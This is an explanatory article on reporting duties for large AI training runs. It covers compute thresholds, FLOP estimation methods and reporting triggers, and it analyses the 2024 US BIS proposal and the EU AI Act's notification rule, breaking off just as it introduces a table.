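# Reporting AI training runs at planning, at threshold crossing or after completion

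## Training runs, compute thresholds and the three moments at which a report can fall due

Several governments require AI developers to report their largest training runs, or have proposed to. A training run is the process in which an AI model learns from data on a set of computers, and the rules usually apply to runs that use more than a fixed amount of computation. Drafters must also choose whether the report falls due when the developer decides to carry out the run, when the computation passes the fixed amount, or when training ends. An early report gives the authority time to act before the developer has spent the money and has the model, but it can't include final figures because the model doesn't exist yet.

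### What happens in a training run

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called its architecture. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe training as repeatedly exposing the model to data while its parameters adapt. For a language model, the data come as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the basic task is to predict the next token.

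Developers train models in two stages. The first, pre-training, is long and takes most of the computation. In it, the model learns from a large and varied body of text and other material. In post-training, the developer adapts and improves the model using smaller sets of chosen examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn through reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants.

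Post-training used to add little to a model's total training compute. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning, one common form of it, usually took about 1% as much computation as pre-training, though they knew of one large model at about 14%. A year later, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent roughly 20% of the budget for its R1 model on post-training. EU law includes post-training in the total, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to measure again each time.

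The developer plans the run and pays for it, and the authority, which in the EU is the European Commission, receives the report. Many developers rent their chips from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure, whose billing records show how many chips a customer had and for how long. Some developers run their own data centres, in which case no independent company holds a second set of records.

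### Two ways to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is easy to confuse with the figure chip makers advertise, which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, the chip's rating is the car's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at full capacity for a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 such chips. EU law sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

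The European Commission (2025) describes two methods of counting in the annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieves. In one of the Commission's examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100s, so N × L is 720 million chip-seconds. With a rounded peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, C is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of the EU threshold.

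Utilisation is the uncertain number in this formula. Erben and colleagues give a normal range of 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the result of an earlier step. A developer who makes the estimate before the run has to forecast utilisation.

The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about four. The Commission's example is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The formula holds for dense models, which use all their parameters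 on every token. Many recent models activate only some of their parameters at a time, and for those P should include only the active ones.

Estimates of a run's compute vary with the method and with how much the estimator knows about the run. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP from a detailed count that allowed for very long texts, a difference of about 6%. Hardware and model estimates for the same run agree less closely and can differ by a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, rates the model-based count as more precise in its *Issue Brief* and the hardware-based one as suitable for a first assessment. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and does not require the developer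 to disclose its architecture or the size of its dataset, though they would ask for both figures as a check.

The Commission lets developers choose their method if the result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%. One reason it gives for this allowance is that some estimates are made before training ends. An error of this size makes no difference far above the threshold, but near it, a developer that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10^25 and be over the threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, already uses the Commission's hardware formula to break down the models' training compute. It lists separately the 32 chips that graded the model's answers during each stage of reinforcement learning.

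### Why laws use compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It has two properties that make it attractive to legislators, and both affect when a report can fall due.

A developer can estimate a run's compute before training begins. The model-based formula needs only the planned number of parameters and tokens, and training is expensive enough to give every developer a reason to plan both carefully. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the hardware for a run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming what they call a rather optimistic price for chips and excluding staff and experiments. These costs also keep universities and small firms from training runs large enough for the law to cover.

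Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud provider knows the number of chips and the hours they ran, and can multiply these by peak speed and a plausible utilisation rate to get an upper bound on the run's compute, without seeing the data or the architecture. Erben and colleagues note that this check is less useful where the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, and that a developer can evade it by splitting the work among several providers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more broadly that compute is unusually easy to govern, partly because large installations are detectable and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain.

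### The objection that compute is a poor measure of risk

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, led the research arm of the AI company Cohere when she wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which calls the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Her evidence is that small models keep outperforming large ones. Aya 23 8B easily beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters, and better data, better training methods and extra computation at the time of use can all improve a model's abilities without a matching rise in training compute. She adds that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary for policymakers, argues that compute does not determine a model's abilities, and that those abilities do not determine how much harm the model causes, since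 harm depends on where and how people use it.

Heim and Koessler concede much of this. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with ability, and ability with risk, but each link is loose, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They disagree with Hooker about what the threshold is for. They would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that warrant a notice, tests and a risk assessment, and would base the required safeguards on the test results. They compare this to EU law on online platforms, which requires a risk assessment from any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though a user count doesn't measure harm either.

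This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, at least while the duty is light, because a developer that trains a harmless model above the threshold only has to write a report. The number of reports may still become a burden on the authority. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

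Calling the threshold a filter is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a filter does nothing about a model it never catches. Recent evidence makes this problem look serious for the higher threshold. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, cites Anthropic's disclosure that its leading models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less. A reply in the thread adds that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may well exceed the figure. Even so, a duty that starts above 10^26 would miss several models at or near the front of the field. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also warns that computation at the time of use can raise a model from below a threshold to the level of models above it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no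 existing threshold regime attaches any duty to that computation.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts to the models released each year, and would combine compute with other measures in a risk index. This is workable for a report due after training, when there is a model to test, but much harder for one due before training. The model's abilities cannot be tested yet, and a developer cannot easily plan around a threshold that moves with its competitors' releases. Erben and colleagues raise this planning problem about moving thresholds in general. Hooker's criticism of compute is therefore stronger for late reports than for early ones, when there is little else to measure.

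### Planning, crossing and completion triggers

Under a **planning trigger**, a developer must report when it intends to carry out a run above the threshold. The rule has to specify what counts as evidence of intent, such as an approved budget or a reservation of chips. Plans change, so an authority will receive some reports about runs that are scaled down or never start.

Under a **crossing trigger**, the report is due once the compute used so far passes the threshold. The developer has to keep a running total, which it can calculate with either formula from the chip-hours or tokens so far. How early the report comes depends on the size of the run. At a steady pace, a run that uses four times the threshold crosses it a quarter of the way through, while one that ends 5% above the threshold crosses it when training is almost over.

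Under a **completion trigger**, the report is due after the run ends, often when the developer releases the model. By then the figures are final, and the developer can add test results.

The trigger fixes only the first of three dates. The second is the filing deadline, which the law may set days or months after the triggering event, and the third is the day the authority can act on the report. Suppose a developer commits its chips to a run on 1 March and starts training on 8 March, under a planning trigger with a two-week deadline. The report may arrive on 15 March, a week into the run. If the authority then needs four weeks to assign experts and set up its tests, a figure Erben and colleagues use as an illustration, it is ready on 12 April, five weeks into training. So a planning trigger does not guarantee a report before training starts, and if its deadline is long enough, the report can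 arrive later than it would under a threshold-crossing trigger with a short deadline.

### What a developer knows at each stage

A law can only require a developer to report what it knows at the time. Erben and colleagues divide the development of a large model into six "knowledge points" and list an advantage and a drawback of reporting at each.

| Knowledge point | Time relative to training | What the developer knows | Advantage of reporting then | Drawback |
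|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before | Ideas for the architecture, approximate number of parameters, the most compute it could have | Earliest notice, longest time to prepare | Very high uncertainty |
| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough number of parameters, amount of data, preliminary training plan | Early notice with basic specifications | Compute estimate still quite uncertain |
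| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | Estimate rests on experimental data | Some uncertainty; the method may still change |
| Commitment of resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, committed chips, finished training pipeline | Confident estimate before the main expense | Little time for the authority to prepare |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of compute and utilisation | Direct measurement becomes possible | Resources already committed; late for prevention |
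| Completion of training | After the full run, typically 2–6 months | Final compute | Complete accuracy | Too late for preventive action |

Scaling experiments are small trial runs that a developer uses to predict how the full-sized model will turn out. Before running them, the developer knows roughly how many chips it will have, which limits the size of the run, but not how much of that capacity one model will take. The experiments let it forecast utilisation from its own measurements. When it commits resources, it can report the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and a shortest and longest duration, which an authority could enter directly into the hardware formula.

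The intervals are informed guesses, because companies disclose little about how they work and Erben and colleagues drew on limited public data and informal conversations with employees. The intervals are also not quite consistent. In the study's table, developers commit resources at most two weeks before training. In its summary, developers are reasonably certain one to three weeks ahead, and allocation decisions are final three to four weeks ahead. Depending on which estimate is right, an authority that needs four weeks to prepare could be ready on the first day of training or only a month into it.

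A planning trigger could fit any of the first four rows, and a completion trigger fits the last. No row covers the threshold crossing, which happens somewhere between the start and the end of training. In a run with a fixed plan, the developer learns little from the crossing because its compute estimate was already good before training began. Erben and colleagues therefore favour a first notice when the developer commits resources. They add that this assumes the run has a clear beginning, which may not be the case when a developer keeps updating the same model.

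## The US proposal of 2024: quarterly reports on runs planned within six months

The United States came close to adopting a planning trigger in 2024. The proposal built on Executive Order 14110, a broad directive to federal agencies on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

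Companies had to describe their ongoing and planned training and how they protected it against attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained model's parameters) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behavior. A separate part of the order covered cloud providers and their foreign customers.

The duty to report began when a company intended to train a model, but the order's provisional threshold covered any model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model that a company only intends to train doesn't fit this description. The definition of a dual-use foundation model raises the same difficulty, because nobody can show before training that a model will be good at dangerous tasks. The word "potential" leaves some room for forecasts but doesn't settle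 how much a company must foresee.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, sent out a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The survey went to companies BIS had identified as developing such models or planning to. BIS later described this as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The answers are confidential, but a comment from the software industry association SIIA (2024) suggests that BIS asked about benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators.

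### What a company would have had to file

BIS then proposed a rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September, that would make the reports regular. It covered US citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the country, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. They would have to notify BIS by email if they were engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned to engage in one within six months.

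One such activity was a training run using more than 10^26 operations, counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two. The other was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a large computing cluster, defined as linked machines with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. A separate survey was to cover biological models, which had a lower threshold.

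The proposed rule dropped the order's past-tense wording and applied the compute threshold to the training run itself. Developers would have to report a run above the threshold whether or not the future model would meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, although BIS wrote that it had such models in mind. A compute threshold suits reporting at the planning stage because developers can forecast compute much better than dangerous abilities.

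Notices were due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. In the rule's example, a notice due on 15 April had to include everything planned until 15 October. In its introduction to the rule, BIS instead counted the six months from the end of the quarter, so the same notice would cover plans only until 30 September. A final version would have had to resolve this two-week discrepancy.

Each quarterly notice would have covered the next six months, so successive notices would have overlapped. If a company had already planned a run by April and it was due to start on 1 October, the company would have reported it in both April and July. A run due to start on 20 October would have first appeared in the July notice. If companies planned early enough, BIS would have learned of every run between three and six months before it began.

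The email only had to identify the activities. BIS would reply with detailed questions, which would start a series of deadlines. The dates below assume that BIS responds on the day it receives each filing and that the company takes all the time allowed.

| Step | Time allowed | Date after an April notice |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of applicable activities | Fixed quarterly date | 15 April |
| Answers to BIS's questions | 30 days | 15 May |
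| Correction of incomplete answers | 14 days, repeated until complete | 29 May |
| Answers to clarifying questions | 7 days, with extensions on request | 5 June |

These are the earliest dates for a company that takes all the time it is allowed, because the rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions. A company that planned to start training in mid-May could file on time and begin its run before BIS had received all of its answers.

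A company that stopped such work would still have had to affirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had no applicable activities, after which it could stop reporting. If its last notice was due in April 2025, its affirmations would have run from July 2025 to January 2027. They would have taken little effort to make, and they would have required a former developer to state in writing that it was not planning another run.

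### The estimated burden and the dispute over frequency

BIS estimated that the survey would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It described these companies as well-resourced technology companies and noted that the threshold for models was higher than all or virtually all models then in use. The first notices about training would therefore mostly have covered planned runs.

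Trade associations called the estimate too low. CCIA (2024), which represents computer, internet and telecommunications companies, divided the 5,000 hours by 15 to get 333 per company and wrote that this "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA reported that its members found such reporting takes considerably more time. In *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the staff a company would have to bring together: those who run the computing infrastructure, those who build and test the models, the lawyers, and the business teams that forecast how much computing customers will need. The business teams matter mostly to cloud companies, which would have to report planned clusters.

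None of the three gave a figure of its own. The Chamber also treated 333 hours as the maximum per company, when it is the minimum. If only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend 1,000. Even so, the reporting burden is small compared with the cost of training. Ten times 333 hours would be about 3,300 hours a year, less than two full-time employees work, while Heim and Koessler put the hardware rental for a single run at 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an advocacy group that supported the rule, likewise called the costs minimal compared with those of developing the models. The associations' point that the work would fall on a few technical experts is more convincing.

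CCIA and SIIA wanted to file less often, once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted to file once a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. With a six-month look-ahead, less frequent filing would considerably weaken a planning trigger. If companies filed every six months, the windows would no longer overlap, and the warning before a run would range from six months to almost nothing. If they filed once a year, runs that started in the second half of the reporting year would not be reported in advance. A company that filed in January would list its plans up to July, and BIS would not hear of an August run until the following January, when many such runs would already be over.

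The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, supported the quarterly schedule and considered anything less frequent than half-yearly insufficient (MIRI 2024). It proposed that BIS tie the interval between reports to the typical length of large training runs and shorten it if developers predicted their own plans poorly. The length of runs is a better basis for the interval than the amount of paperwork because it reflects how quickly the reported activity can begin and end.

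CCIA also suggested that a company that had already reported an activity could simply affirm that it was continuing, as long as nothing had changed. This would have eased the burden with less downside for the government. In its introduction to the rule, BIS promised a similar notification for companies with no updates, but the text of the rule provided only for an affirmation of no applicable activities. SIIA and the Chamber were also unsure whether a cluster in continuous use had to appear in every report. Most of the work lay in answering the questions, so BIS could have kept the quarterly email and asked for detailed answers only when something was new.

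### When an idea becomes a plan

The order referred to companies "demonstrating an intent". BIS's introduction used "having the intent to develop", and the rule itself applied to anyone who "plans" an activity within six months. None of the three texts defined its term. Mozilla (2024), which develops the Firefox browser and open-source AI tools, asked BIS to specify when a project or idea counts as planned. It gave the examples of a start-up's project in early internal development and a plan without the resources to carry it out. It expected a clearer definition to improve compliance and spare BIS unnecessary notices.

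Whether the trigger gives early warning depends on how a "plan" is defined. On Erben and colleagues' timeline, a developer three to six months before training is still planning its infrastructure and can't estimate the compute of a particular run with any confidence. If the definition covers ideas at this stage, BIS gets months of notice, but it also gets reports of many runs that will change size or never happen.

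If a plan instead exists only once the company has committed chips to a final configuration, the notice becomes far more reliable. But companies usually make that commitment no more than a few weeks before training, and the next filing date may be up to three months away, so most first reports would arrive after training had started. This stricter definition would therefore need a deadline that runs from the date of the commitment rather than a quarterly one.

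An approved budget or a signed contract for chips would be a reasonable compromise. Both leave documents that an authority can ask for, and companies often need them well before they finish designing the model. But they don't always point to one run, because a company may buy chips for several models, for experiments or to serve customers, and decide later how to divide them. The order's word "demonstrating" perhaps implied outward evidence of this kind, rather than a plan that exists only in internal discussions.

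BIS could also have based the reporting duty on "knowledge", a term the rule defined by reference to the export regulations but never used in its operative parts. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, which an authority may infer from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A company would then have had to notify BIS if it knew, in this sense, that it would carry out a large run within six months. The duty would have depended on what managers could foresee rather than what they intended, so a company could not have avoided reporting by postponing formal approval of a run that all its staff expected.

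The duty to report clusters offered a partial check on undeclared plans. A machine at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days, at full capacity. At 40% utilisation it would take 29 days. If an authority knows where these machines are, it also knows who could carry out a large run, even if they don't declare one. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed extending this check with a registry of large collections of chips and with reports from chip makers on large sales.

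CCIA also found the definition of a training run unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities. Both CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to adopt the Frontier Model Forum's principles for calculating compute, because the rule neither prescribed a method nor allowed a margin of error. A company planning a run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore leave it out of its report in good faith, even though a modest error in forecasting utilisation would put the run over the threshold.

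Mozilla raised a harder case for the idea of intent, in which a volunteer contributes to an open-source project that eventually passes the threshold. The volunteer may not know who started the project or what its other members plan. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, a submission from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy group, adds that it is often unclear who owns an open-source model. The problem is less serious at 10^26 FLOP, because somebody has to provide tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, and BIS could have required that organisation to report. Omaar would also replace the compute threshold with a performance threshold, but like Hooker's alternatives, this would be hard to apply before training.

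### When the plan changes

Under the proposed rule, a company would correct an outdated plan in its next quarterly report. If it decided in May to enlarge a run from 8 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, BIS would find out in July. The rule also covered runs already under way, so the company would still have to report a run in progress on the filing date, but BIS would not learn of it before it began.

MIRI thought such changes likely, because AI progresses too fast for developers to know everything they will do in the next six months. It proposed that a company that unexpectedly decides on a run above the threshold should notify BIS promptly, for example within one business week. This would also remove the incentive to start a risky run just after a filing date. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, similarly recommended reports outside the quarterly schedule to capture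 sudden breakthroughs in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*.

Chaudhry also wanted companies to report unforeseen behavior in a model within one week of discovering it. He defined this behavior as a dual-use capability that nobody would reasonably have expected from the company's planned activities. Under this definition, the original plan would have been the baseline for judging what was unforeseen, so the first notice would have needed to describe the model's expected abilities in some detail.

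These proposals would have corrected the main weakness of the quarterly calendar, and a notice of one changed decision takes far less work than another full questionnaire. They still need a rule about which changes matter. Developers adjust their settings constantly in the weeks before a run, and a duty to report every adjustment would send the authority more notices than it could read. A workable version might require a new notice when the expected compute passes the threshold, the start date moves by more than a month or the company cancels the run. If the rule leaves out cancellations, an authority may keep experts waiting for a model that nobody will train.

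### Questions about a model that does not exist

BIS's follow-up questions had to address red-team results, even for a company that had reported only a planned run. The requirement concerned the performance of "any developed" model, so the company could describe its schedule and security measures, give test results for earlier models, and leave the section on the new model empty.

If a company reported a plan in April, trained the model from September to December and tested it in January and February, its first full set of results might not reach BIS until the following April's notice, a year after the original one. The proposed rule would not have prevented the company from releasing the model in March. A planning trigger therefore needs a second report after testing, and its deadline must be tied to the release rather than the quarter if BIS is to receive it before the public gets the model.

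Questions about a planned run can cover which dangerous abilities the developer intends to test for, at what stages of training, and which results would lead it to change its plans. SIIA objected to questions that focus on a "pause" in development, arguing that asking whether a company has put the right safeguards in place is often more useful. But before a run starts, what would make the company stop is one of the few safety questions it can answer in full.

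To fill part of the gap, Chaudhry wanted the first report to summarise all of the company's earlier applicable activities and its current safety measures, so that BIS could judge a planned run against the company's record. He asked for the later test reports to include raw data, anomalous results and anonymised profiles of the testers, because an average score can hide a rare but dangerous result.

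Reports about plans are also more commercially sensitive than reports about finished products, because they would show a competitor what a company is going to build. CCIA and SIIA objected to sending the reports by email. CCIA also wanted the rule to exempt them explicitly from freedom-of-information requests, and SIIA asked BIS to clarify whether they would be exempt. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule but also recommended an encrypted platform. BIS had already promised to treat the information as confidential under the Defense Production Act, the statute on which it based the rule.

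### A power to collect information

The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the President to take measures to keep American industry able to supply the national defense. The section that BIS relied on permits the government to require reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony, including for studies of industrial capacity. BIS had long used it to survey other industries.

BIS justified the AI reports in the same terms. It wanted to know how many companies were developing, or could develop, these models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military use, and whether the government should stimulate their development. One official purpose was therefore to secure a supply of advanced models, whereas MIRI's comment expressed the hope that the information might help to prevent or halt dangerous development.

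The proposed rule would not have given BIS the power to stop a run. A company could have started training without getting approval, meeting a safety standard or waiting for BIS to respond. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) noted that the proposal did not itself restrict the activities, though the information could lead to further regulation. If BIS had learned in April of an alarming run planned for September, the government would have had five months to persuade the company or find another legal basis for intervening.

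The most obvious use for the reports was in setting export controls. Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, expected that the reports could inform future limits on foreign access to the models. Winston & Strawn (2024), another law firm, described the reports as advance notice of activities whose export to China the government might want to restrict. Export controls govern who receives a model or the technology behind it, so they would not necessarily stop an American company from training one in the United States.

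The Center for AI Policy warned that reporting cannot guarantee responsible conduct, and called for mandatory safety measures or clearer liability to change companies' incentives. It also urged Congress to authorise the reporting duty explicitly. A statute would have been harder to undo than an executive order, which a president can revoke without Congress.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Another order three days later directed officials to review immediately all actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order (text reproduced by AILA, the American Immigration Lawyers Association). The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports from AI developers, but it did not in itself remove BIS's general power to survey industry, which rested on an older order and on the Defense Production Act.

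The proposed rule never took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024, two months before the revocation. BIS has published no final version since, and no formal withdrawal is publicly known. As of December 2026, no company is required to file the quarterly notices. The January 2024 survey is the only part of the scheme for developers that BIS is known to have carried out.

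According to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*, Trump has himself since signed an order that would let officials see powerful new models up to 30 days early so that they can prepare for security risks. A draft of the order had set the limit at 90 days.

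## The EU AI Act: notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing it will be met

The European Union also chose to require notice at the planning stage and, unlike the United States, put the requirement into force. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, a June 2024 regulation, has required developers to give notice of very large general-purpose AI models, if possible before training ends. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office.

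Article 51 puts the most advanced of these models in a separate class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to establish before a model exists, but under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also decide that a model below this threshold belongs in the class.

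### Two events that start the clock

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page requires a model's "provider", the Act's term for the company responsible for it, to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". A provider that has its figures ready sooner therefore shouldn't wait until the last day.

The two weeks start when the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or when "it becomes known that it will be met". In practice, a model meets the condition when its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1) thus combines a crossing trigger and a planning trigger.

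The two-week period is best read as starting when the threshold is met or when the developer knows it will be met, whichever comes first. In most runs the developer knows well before the crossing, and if it could wait until then to start counting, the words about knowledge would have no effect. On this reading, the crossing matters mainly for a developer that didn't expect it, for example because it extended a run it had planned to keep small.

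Article 52(1) does not specify who has to know, or how certain they must be. Taken literally, "will be met" would require certainty, which nobody has about a run that may still fail. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply a less strict standard, under which notice may be due before training is complete if the developer can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold.

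This is close to the "knowledge" standard that BIS defined but never used in its proposed US rule. Under either standard, a developer would gain nothing by delaying formal approval.

The Act has the same difficulty with tenses as the US executive order. The notice must contain the information needed to demonstrate that the requirement "has been met", which a developer cannot demonstrate for a run that hasn't begun, so the Commission accepts an estimate under its guidelines.

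Recital 112, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose but impose no duties of their own, gives the reason for the planning trigger. According to the recital, training takes considerable planning, including the "upfront allocation of compute resources", so developers can know whether a model would meet the threshold "before the training is completed". This wording doesn't specify how long before, so it would still be true of a developer that found out in the final week.

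In its guidelines, the Commission goes further than the recital and says that a developer should estimate its compute before the main pre-training run starts, because planning and allocation come before that run. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. A developer that had reserved enough chips for 5 × 10^25 FLOP would struggle to persuade a court that it did not know it would meet the threshold.

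### Making the estimate before the run

If the estimate is above the threshold, the European Commission expects a notice within two weeks. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total passes the threshold or is going to. This takes almost no work for a model planned at a tenth of the threshold, but for one planned at nine tenths, the developer has to keep the same running total it would need if developers only had to report on crossing the threshold.

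The guidelines require an estimate before the run but don't specify how long before. A developer that completes its estimate the evening before training starts can file 13 days into the run and still meet the deadline.

The notice can be short, but it must include the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the developer arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. The Commission also expects developers to document their assumptions and the uncertainty of the estimate.

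Deciding what to count takes more work than filling in the notice. As a general rule, the developer should count all computation that has contributed or will contribute to the model's abilities. That includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model), unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to include the computation for all 100.

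The developer can leave out computation for testing the model, for failed experiments and for training auxiliary models, such as those that grade answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out computation for training a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to train the new one.

The rule on discarded data can decide whether a notice is due. Suppose a developer plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The model-based formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Of those tokens, 1.5 trillion are synthetic and were selected as the best fifth of the 7.5 trillion tokens that a private model of the same size generated.

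Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the synthetic data adds 2 × 10^11 × 7.5 × 10^12, or 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must notify. If it counted only the tokens it kept, it would get 9.3 × 10^24 and conclude that it had no duty to notify. To estimate the total before training, the developer therefore has to forecast how much data it will reject as well as how long the run will take.

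### Models outside the duty

The Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission's examples include access through a programming interface, a public download and a chatbot on a website. The duty does not cover a model that its developer never offers in the EU, even if its training compute is far above the threshold.

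Internal use is harder to classify. The Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model used only for a company's own research would probably not count as placed on the market. If the same model wrote most of the code for a product on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that it was essential to providing that product.

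A developer can also exclude the EU when it supplies a model to a company elsewhere. If the exclusion is clear and unequivocal and the customer still builds the model into a product for the European market, the customer becomes the responsible provider. It would then have to submit the notice for a training run that it did not carry out, and it may not know how much compute the run used.

The market condition is hard to reconcile with a duty that arises before training. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and every model in training could fit that description. Read literally, the exclusion would mean that developers had nothing to notify until release, which would contradict Article 52(1). The Commission avoids this result by treating a model's life as beginning with its main pre-training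 run, and it expects notices from developers that plan to train a model to place on the market.

That makes the developer's commercial plans part of the trigger. A company that trains a model for the American market and decides a year later to sell it in Europe seems to owe no notice until it changes its plans. The Commission would then receive the notice after training is complete, even though the rule can require notice at the planning stage.

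Some very large models are also too specialised to qualify. The Commission's examples include models that only play chess, transcribe speech or simulate the weather. A model trained on biological sequences that could do nothing else would probably not qualify either. BIS, by contrast, wanted to cover such models at a lower threshold than other models.

Openly released models get no such exemption, because the Act's exceptions for free and open-source models don't cover models with systemic risk. In a joint project, the coordinator is usually responsible, though sometimes the consortium itself is. This partly addresses the problem of the open-source volunteer that Mozilla raised about the US proposal, because the authority has one organisation to ask.

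### A first notice, a fuller one and a final one

Erben and colleagues recommended that developers send a notice for each model when they have committed the compute, a more detailed one after training, and another once they have finished the model. Their study is outside advice to the Commission and does not represent its position.

The table adds the Act's two-week deadline to each of the study's three differing estimates of the earliest moment.

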